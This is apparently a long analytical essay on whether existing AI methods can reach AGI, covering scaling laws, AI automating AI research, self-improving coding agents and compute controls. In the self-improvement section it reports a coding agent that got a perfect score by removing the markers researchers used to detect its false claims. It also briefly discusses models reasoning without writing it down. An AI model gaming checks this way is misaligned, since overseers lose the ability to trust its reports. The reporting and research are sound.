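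## Have existing methods been enough so far?

Up to December 2026, existing methods have been enough for very large advances, though scaling is only part of the reason. We don't yet know whether they are enough for AGI. The prosaic assumption covers any combination of existing methods, so it is weaker than the claim that scaling alone will produce AGI. Much of the evidence against scaling alone is therefore not evidence against prosaic AGI.

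### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much a model will improve if its developers use more of some resource, such as computing power. The usual measure of improvement is the loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Developers average this over text they kept out of training. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms.

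In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many language models of different sizes. Their plots, which the podcast CoRecursive reproduces, show loss falling as a power law in compute, data and parameters. For compute, the law is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α,

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, C₀ is a constant and α is about 0.05. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a drop of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times.

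These returns are poor but predictable. A company could fit the curve to cheap models and estimate the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. The formula can't hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Later versions therefore include a minimum loss, and extra compute reduces the loss less and less as it approaches that minimum. A scaling law also doesn't show what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

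### The fall in loss since early 2026

Companies rarely publish their models' losses, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures are for base models, which have been pretrained to predict text but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested the models on part of its codebase that it had held out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

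METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the 13 models that OpenAI had released figures for. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Under a standard scaling law, the fall should have slowed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year for a decade. At a steady rate, the loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each yearly drop is slightly smaller than the last. A floor on the loss would make the drops smaller still.

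The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits it held out little data. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress around 2024 and made the early part of the curve look too flat, but it wouldn't explain a steep fall two years later. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 base model on the same text with the same tokens and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least one other company can reach similar losses.

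### More compute or better methods?

A developer can lower the loss by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. "Effective compute" combines the two into the amount of compute the developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. If a company has four times the hardware and its training methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

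Under the 2020 law, the fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 in OpenAI's figures takes roughly (0.99/0.76)^20, or 200, times as much effective compute. Spread over the four years or so since GPT-3.5, this is a little under fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute across the field grows about tenfold a year, from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). The fall in loss over the whole period therefore doesn't require a breakthrough.

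The uneven pace is harder to explain. Starting from a loss of 0.9, a drop of 0.022 in a year takes only about 1.6 times as much effective compute, while a drop of 0.156 takes about 45 times as much. These estimates are crude, since the exponent comes from ordinary web text rather than code, and a floor on the loss would make both of them larger. But the contrast fits Mowshowitz's reading that OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of the company's progress came from work after pretraining. If so, some of the acceleration in 2026 is OpenAI catching up on pretraining, which it had neglected.

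OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. It doesn't say how much of the gain came from research and how much from compute, and this can't be worked out from the loss figures. Figures from Anthropic suggest that methods matter a great deal. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and much less for many of them. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which was well within reach in 2024, takes about a sixteenth of 10^26 FLOP.

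Methods can improve without better ideas about intelligence. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026), Patel and Han separated the gains from newer training text from the gains from newer recipes for building and training models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on many combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

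Much of the improvement in training text came from better filtering. The 2019 collection contained web pages that enough Reddit users had upvoted, about 9 billion tokens. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web and used a classifier trained to pick out pages likely to help a model. This is useful engineering and involves no new theory of how minds work.

The experiment probably understates what the newer recipes contributed. Patel and Han point out that many inventions in model design matter because they let developers use more compute, for example by keeping very large training runs from breaking down. Those problems don't arise in models trained with at most 10^19 FLOP. Large models may also need less careful filtering, because they have enough capacity to learn from poor text without losing what they learn from good text.

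### What developers added to scaling

The clearest evidence against scaling alone comes from models with almost the same loss and very different abilities. Kaplan, who led the work on the 2020 scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to OpenAI and compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

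| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores well below o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

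The timing also fits. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when leading labs turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering.

Reinforcement learning is decades old, and Pachocki's account implies that applying it to reasoning isn't a new idea about intelligence. He describes pretraining as creating a model's abilities and later training as eliciting them. GPT-4 could already use written reasoning productively, and OpenAI built its reasoning models by training that ability further.

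On the other hand, these models are based on a substantial claim about thinking, that a mind can solve harder problems by working on them for longer. Earlier language models used roughly the same computation on every token, whether they were adding two small numbers or planning a proof. Nobody could have predicted the jump from GPT-4o to o3 from a scaling law, since the loss barely changed.

The word "elicit" also covers different cases. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and the trained model solves it every time, training has made a rare success reliable. If the base model would never have solved it, training has added an ability. Both could happen in the same model. Even so, the case that a new idea was involved looks weak. People have long known that hard problems take more time and that working on paper helps, and chess programs were searching longer to find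 better moves before neural language models existed.

Developers have also given models tools, such as programs that run the code they write or check their proofs. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that much of the recent advance in coding probably came from code interpreters, verification and "harnesses", the software that surrounds a model and manages its work. He saw this as a vindication of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules.

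OpenAI's figures have since made part of that argument harder to sustain. The networks themselves were improving unusually fast in the months when Marcus wrote. But he may well be right that tools mattered too, which would be evidence against scaling alone but not against prosaic AGI. Code interpreters and proof checkers existed long before Christiano introduced the term in 2016. An AGI made by connecting a neural network to them would need good engineering but no new theory of intelligence.

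Teams of agents are a similar case. In one system that Genewein and colleagues mention, many agents propose medical hypotheses and enter them in a tournament to find new uses for existing drugs. Human science has long worked through rival proposals and criticism, and in 2007 Hall suggested organising a community of machines in the same way. Large teams might still have abilities that nobody predicts from studying one agent. Such abilities would be unknown unknowns even if the idea behind the teams were familiar.

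Developers have so far got a long way by combining old ideas at a new scale, but safety researchers may still need new methods. They now rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and Kaplan accepts that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a certain limit until they reach a monitoring milestone, such as a successor to this method. If a new idea matters because it forces alignment researchers to start again, scaling alone may have the same effect.

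### Can existing methods produce new ideas?

Some sceptics argue that systems trained on human text can recombine what people have written but can't go beyond it. In *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) argues that a model that learns by approximating its training data does best on things with many examples in the data, and novel things by definition have few. Bennett concludes that scaled-up models such as GPT-4 "struggle with novelty and always will".

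Mathematics is a good place to test the "always", because nobody can copy the proof of an open problem from the training data, and a computer can check the answer. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026. In one, OpenAI used AI to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a "finite-time blowup" when an outside force acts on the fluid. This means that a smooth flow can break down after a limited time. Another is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, written so that the proof-checking language Lean can verify it. The conjecture roughly states that, for most inputs, an ordinary algorithm can estimate a quantum algorithm's answer without looking up vastly more of the data, so quantum computers need structured problems to gain a huge advantage.

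These results require different kinds of originality. One flow that breaks down is enough to prove that a blowup is possible, so a sceptic could attribute that success to a very long search. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture covers every quantum algorithm of the relevant kind, so no example can prove it, and a proof needs an argument that works for all of them. Search may have helped there too, but human mathematicians also try many approaches and discard most of them, and people usually accept that the one that works is a new idea.

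Current methods can therefore produce new ideas, at least in mathematics. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that the groundbreaking results began when it upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz cautions that the lower loss may not have caused these results, because everything else was improving at the same time. Either way, the model was built with the same family of methods as GPT-4.

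A weaker version of Bennett's argument still holds. Genewein and colleagues say that results like these are possible today only with a great deal of money and computing power. Bennett had accepted that scale will "eventually work", but objected that the case for scale depended entirely on the word "eventually". The proofs show that it depends on that word less than Bennett thought, but they don't show that the methods are efficient. A new idea in mathematics also isn't necessarily a new idea about intelligence. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of discoveries about pretraining could come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing. If one of them changed how people understand learning, an AGI built on it might no longer be prosaic.

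### What the sceptics say now

The strongest objection today is that current methods learn inefficiently, which limits what they can do outside training. Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources, and AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Suppose two learners each watch three demonstrations of table repair and can then fix tables perfectly. Bennett argues that the one that needs fewer examples to learn will also be able to fix something the other can't, such as a chair. On this view, training on more tables hides a system's inefficient learning but doesn't fix it.

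Several prominent researchers have made major career decisions based on a similar diagnosis. The computer scientist Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that develops "world models". These models learn from data such as video to predict how an abstract description of a scene will change, so they don't have to predict every word or pixel. LeCun has long argued that language models can't plan in the physical world because text contains too little information about how that world works.

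Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, called language models a dead end in a September 2025 interview. He said they imitate people and then mostly stop learning, whereas an animal keeps learning from the results of its own actions. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is a classic argument for scaling, though. It says that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, and Sutton objects that language models rely on human knowledge too.

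Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on. A year later, he argued that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, and that models generalise dramatically worse than people. The prediction about pretraining looks premature after the fall in loss in 2026. Patel and Han still take the shortage of data seriously, because developers can filter a fixed collection of text only so much and the experiment didn't test whether text written by AI can make up for the shortage. They expect progress in pretraining to stall if it can't, but they have no particular reason to think it can't.

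The complaint about generalisation has more support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that three of four measures of capability sped up when reasoning models arrived. The exception was a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that reinforcement learning hadn't focused on that kind of setting. A method that made models generally more intelligent should help there as well.

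AI's performance at work is another weak point. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to check forecasts of how long a task AI can complete. Naam found AI's real abilities impressive but far below the forecasts, which extrapolate from tidy benchmark tasks with clear right answers. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is evidence that existing methods are taking longer than some people predicted, but it would be evidence that they are not enough only if progress on messy work stopped.

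None of these critics has yet used a different paradigm to build a system that rivals the leading language models across a wide range of tasks. This is weak evidence against their views, since they have had far less money and computing power. Some of their proposals might also count as prosaic. World models and learning from experience were both established research topics by 2016, so an AGI based on them could come from existing ideas that developers had neglected. Bennett likewise expects AGI to combine known tools, and counts o3 as an early hybrid.

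Surveys on this question are easy to misread. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. They answered before the 2026 proofs and fall in loss, so some might now answer differently. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" includes reinforcement learning, tools or a better form of memory. Someone who expects AGI to come from a language model with all three could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected prosaic AGI.

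## How far do AI systems now improve AI?

None of the leading AI systems of 2026 began as a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense. But their developers use them to build their successors, which is much of what a seed AI was supposed to do. How much they contribute depends on the part of the work:

- Writing code for AI development: AI does nearly all of this at Anthropic and much of it at some other companies.
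- Choosing and running experiments: AI does a lot of this under supervision, and does it well when there is a clear score to aim for.
- Improving training methods: AI has found useful improvements, but the best-documented ones are small.
- Running the whole loop without people: no AI does this yet.

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to pass through a stage in which it does a significant share of the work while people provide nearly all the creativity. Today's language models are roughly at that stage, although they reached it without the built-in sense for code he had in mind.

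### Writing the code

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's IPO prospectus. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution, which could be one line or a large set of changes. According to the article, Anthropic also doesn't say how much of Claude's code is used without human edits. Google has put its share at 75%, but the companies' figures are hard to compare. Thubron points out in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* that some companies count new code, some count code they have shipped, and some include code that AI only helped with.

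Forty-five times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked through the difference using an earlier figure, when Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding and the rest on thinking, writing and discussing results. In a standard economic model, their total output grows by a factor of

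U = M^β,

where M is the growth in code. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, U is about 2.8.

This answer barely depends on how well code can substitute for the other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers have moved most of their coding time to other work. AI must then have made coding about 23 times as fast for code output to grow eightfold, and the time saved makes researchers 2.75 times as productive. If code is a good substitute, researchers now spend nearly all their time coding, at about four times the old speed, and are 3.1 times as productive.

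The weak point is M, because AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when allowed to use AI. People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write, such as a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Kwa still thinks coding agents alone have probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers.

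Research needs computing power as well as researchers. On one estimate that Kwa uses, if researchers become U times as productive, research speeds up by a factor of U^0.55, so a 2.8-fold rise in productivity makes research about 1.8 times as fast. For a 45-fold increase in code, the same two formulas give researchers who are 6.7 times as productive and research that is 2.8 times as fast. These figures are probably too high, because as people generate more code, they could do without more of it.

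### How much of the research does Claude lead?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers all of the company's AI research and development. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, where AI finds a problem, works out and tests a solution, and puts it into use without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at level 3 does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

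Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. In April, the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, overtook its monthly staff costs (excluding pay in shares), according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

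Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other records of its work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. The result also depends on how research is divided into tasks. Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. If a list had ten entries for cleaning data and one for deciding what to work on, an AI could lead ten of the eleven tasks while people still made the most important decision.

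The percentage also doesn't translate directly into speed. If the tasks had to happen one after another, research would be only 1.35 times as fast even if Claude did its 26% instantly. Claude's help with the other 74% could easily matter more.

### Choosing experiments

Current models are good at running experiments that someone else designed. CORE-Bench, for example, gives an AI the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

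Testing how well a model chooses experiments is harder, because bad code can make a good idea fail. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) therefore splits the job in two. The model under test proposes experiments in words and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same one for every participant, writes and runs the code. Human experts worked under the same arrangement.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the benchmark's eight tasks secret so that no model can train on the answers, but they published an example they had not used. In it, the participant has to pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model of fixed design predicts all nine as well as possible. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, but both languages count equally, so the participant has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu.

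Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and took the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. If that attempt needs 40 hours to reach a result and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models used to double every 14 months, but since December 2025 it has doubled every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout.

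Real research rarely comes with such a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the older Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check whether a gain was real.

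Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model compare 540 of the AI submissions with the published literature. Many combined known techniques and a few altered a known technique, but none contained a new component. None of the human submissions did either, so the tasks may not reward invention within 40 hours of computing. TasteVal shows that AI can be very good at improving AI with existing ideas, which is the kind of progress the prosaic route depends on, but it doesn't test whether AI can choose a problem worth solving.

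### Systems that rewrite algorithms or themselves

In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini language models to improve computer programs. People supply a starting program, mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change and write a test that scores every version. Gemini generates changes, and the best-scoring versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

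AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of Gemini's own training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. If every round made training 1% faster, doubling the speed would take about 70 rounds, and the easy gains would probably run out before then. AlphaEvolve couldn't change Gemini's parameters or the test. In Yampolskiy's terms, this is self-improvement with very little recursion, because slightly faster training hardly makes Gemini better at finding the next improvement.

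The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the same year, comes closer to recursion. It is a coding agent, made of a language model and a program that lets the model read files, edit them and run code. The agent rewrites that program, and the new version then tries to fix a set of real software bugs. This test replaces the proof of improvement that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. The system keeps working versions in an archive and picks the next one to modify from there, so a mediocre version can still lead to a good one.

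After 80 rounds, the agent could fix 50% of the bugs, up from 20%. Its changes included better tools for editing files and a step that generates several solutions and picks one. The language model, the test and the rule for choosing which version to modify stayed the same. But an agent that is better at coding is also better at editing its own code, and the gains were smaller when the researchers made the original agent do all the editing. This is a modest case of recursive self-improvement. The gains are probably limited, as the self-optimising compiler's were, because a better surrounding program can improve the same language model's results only so far.

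A loop like this can also improve the score without improving the system. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how rarely they falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

Improving training data may matter more, and neither system works that way. In a report for Google DeepMind, Genewein and colleagues distinguish improvement through code and designs from improvement through data and through division of labour among agents. Their main example of improvement through data is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing itself. It searched for better moves than its network first suggested, trained the network to predict those moves, and repeated the process without changing its design. Language models can do something similar if they think for a long time about a problem and their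 successors train on the answers.

Patel and Han's experiment suggests that this could have a large effect, since they found that newer training text contributed more than newer recipes did. But the rules of chess determine who won, and no such rules exist for judging most of what language models write.

### How fast is the whole loop?

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic from August to October 2026. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

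METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, according to a summary by Globaia. Most of this comes from AI that assists researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers see "signs of life".

None of these measures gives *r*, the returns to capability in the growth model. Estimating *r* requires knowing how much the pace of improvement changes when an AI becomes more capable and nothing else changes. The figures for code and AI-led research describe who does the work, and could be the same whether *r* is 0.5 or 1.5. TasteVal compares models with people on fixed tasks and does not measure how fast models improve.

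METR measured the pace while other things were also changing, such as Anthropic's staff, which grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. Comparing only two periods also can't show whether *r* is rising or falling.

### Will computing power limit the loop?

According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that details of what drives the speedup were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. People outside the company therefore have to argue from economic models and partial data.

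Much of the argument depends on how much faster researchers would have to work, with the same computers, to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated earlier in 2026 that this would take about ten times the speedup it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a speedup of about 40x and argues that about 5x would be enough. The last column of the table gives the exponent that each estimate implies, assuming the pace of progress equals the researchers' speedup raised to that power.

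| Estimate | Speedup of researchers that doubles progress | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Formula that Kwa uses | 3.5 | 0.55 |
| Redwood Research | About 5 | 0.43 |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research understands its model | About 8 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research understands it | About 40 | 0.19 |

If the exponent is low, extra researchers, human or artificial, spend most of their time waiting for computers. METR's finding makes the lowest exponent, 0.19, hard to believe. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, it has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.19, that would require researchers to be more than 20 times as productive. The crude calculation from the 45-fold increase in code suggests they are about 7 times as productive, and even that is probably too high.

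A shortage of computing power would also slow the loop without stopping it. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year. By the same formula, that growth alone raises total research input about 1.6-fold a year.

### Will experiments or judgement limit it?

Genewein and colleagues expect experiments to get larger, so waiting for them may slow the loop more over time. Choosing better experiments helps, as TasteVal shows, and so does predicting results well enough to skip some. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed about half the gap between naively guessing that the score will be the same as last time and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030, so prediction seems unlikely to replace most experiments soon.

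Discoveries may also become harder to make. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical growth in chips' computing power takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades, but a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after little more than a year of growth in effective compute. The additional researchers, human or AI, would still need experiments to learn from.

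Human judgement is the clearest limit at the moment. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck, according to The Decoder. A company could hand the review to AI, but it would then need another way to know whether the work was good. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. A loop needs a measure of general ability that still works when the system is better than the people judging it. Without one, the loop may stall or start to improve the wrong thing, as the agent that removed the markers did.

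Choosing what to work on is especially hard to score. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each labeled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the labels only 77% of the time, even though it designed the benchmark to make agreement high.

A more speculative worry is that AI trained on human writing may be unable to form concepts that people don't already have. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern language model trained on the same amount of text, but with only pre-Newtonian science. They think it very unlikely that such a model could arrive at general relativity. Nobody has run this experiment at full scale. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that models can find new arguments, though perhaps not new basic concepts. Even if the worry is justified, a very large number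 of AI systems doing research at about human level might still greatly speed up AI research.

Whether the loop could sustain itself may depend on how much work remains for people. Jaffe and Sherburn explore this with an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In that model, AI can speed up algorithmic progress on its own if each extra point raises research effort by at least 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the figure at about 9%, but they left out the effect of choosing better experiments. On TasteVal, each extra point has the same effect as about 16% more experimental compute.

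If this also holds for the much larger experiments at leading companies, and AI directs all of them with no spending on human researchers, the loop sustains itself for most values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

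## How does the expected route change what can be governed?

If AI-led research becomes self-sustaining, most of it will run inside a few companies, on models that the public has never used. A government that wanted to slow it down would need to find out about it and have something to restrict. How hard that is depends on the route. Large data centres are much harder to hide than a new idea, and mostly only a company's staff can see how it uses its own models.

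| Expected route | Who could build it | Scarce inputs | What an outsider could see | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing methods | Companies or states with very large budgets | Chips, electricity, data, engineers | Chip orders, data centres, earlier models of the same kind | Years while the data centres go up, months during training |
| New insight (de novo AGI in the narrow sense) | Possibly a small team | The insight and people who can find it | Publications and hiring, or nothing | Possibly none until the system works |
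| Bootstrapping (seed AI) | Whoever has the best model for AI research | That model and computing power for experiments | Little without inside access | Possibly only months, and mainly for insiders |

### What an outsider could see

Scaling leaves the most evidence. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A small number of factories make nearly all the high-end chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors would know where to look.

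However, a data centre training a new model can look much like one answering customers' questions, so the inspector would also need a way to monitor the chips. Counting chips would reveal little about a company that reached prosaic AGI without scaling.

A small team with a new insight would be much harder to find. A few researchers at Google devised the transformer in 2017, and no survey of data centres would have picked them out. The powerful models that use it came later and needed huge clusters to train, which gave the world some warning. A new theory of intelligence would give similar warning only if it also needed scaling. If existing hardware were enough, the first sign visible to outsiders might be the finished system.

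This possibility also affects deterrence between states. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a world in which countries hold back because rivals threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This deterrence is stable only if each country can see what the others are doing. Barnett and Scher think visibility is probably high while training takes many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change.

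Bootstrapping is hard to see even when everyone knows which company to watch. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models in 2026 could argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models. METR's team had not expected to find much, and Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR estimated a speedup of about 2 times.

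### Limits on computing power

Barnett describes a system of controls for governments that decide to stop frontier development. States would ban training runs above a compute threshold and move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory and let rival states verify all these measures. People could keep using existing models.

The plan targets training because a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk, so a company that deleted a dangerous model might never be able to prove that no copy survived.

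A developer could get around the controls through distributed training, which spreads a large run over many clusters that are each too small to attract inspectors. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, inspecting smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett accepts that lower limits would make the inspections more intrusive and that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

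Better training methods cause a more basic problem, because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose a system needs 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year. After three years, it needs

10^26 / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

A ban on training above 10^25 FLOP would prevent the system today but would no longer cover it after a little over two years.

Threefold is a common estimate, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP and shows how much the results vary with the rate. It assumes a 100-day training run on H100 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of their top speed. Today the run would need about 29,000 chips.

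| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after three years | H100s needed after three years | Years until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 15 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 9 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 6 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 | 29 | 4.5 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1, for 13 days | 2.5 |

The estimates vary so much partly because researchers have to compare models that differ in many ways at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that someone who found a fivefold gain between two models released a month apart could carelessly extrapolate it to a yearly improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

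Recent evidence points to the upper part of the two- to sixfold range, or beyond it. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 corresponds very roughly to a 45-fold yearly rise in effective compute. If OpenAI's training compute grew fivefold a year, like that of the largest runs, better methods would account for the other ninefold. Some of that gain probably came from OpenAI catching up on pretraining, so the pace may not last. Sixfold still seems a safer assumption than threefold for a government planning controls today.

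At that rate, a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would stop covering the system after about 15 months. After three years, 17 servers with eight chips each could train it, and many universities and ordinary businesses could house that many servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a lot of hardware from the start. It also predicts that automated research will make the compute requirement fall faster.

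### Does falling compute make the controls useless?

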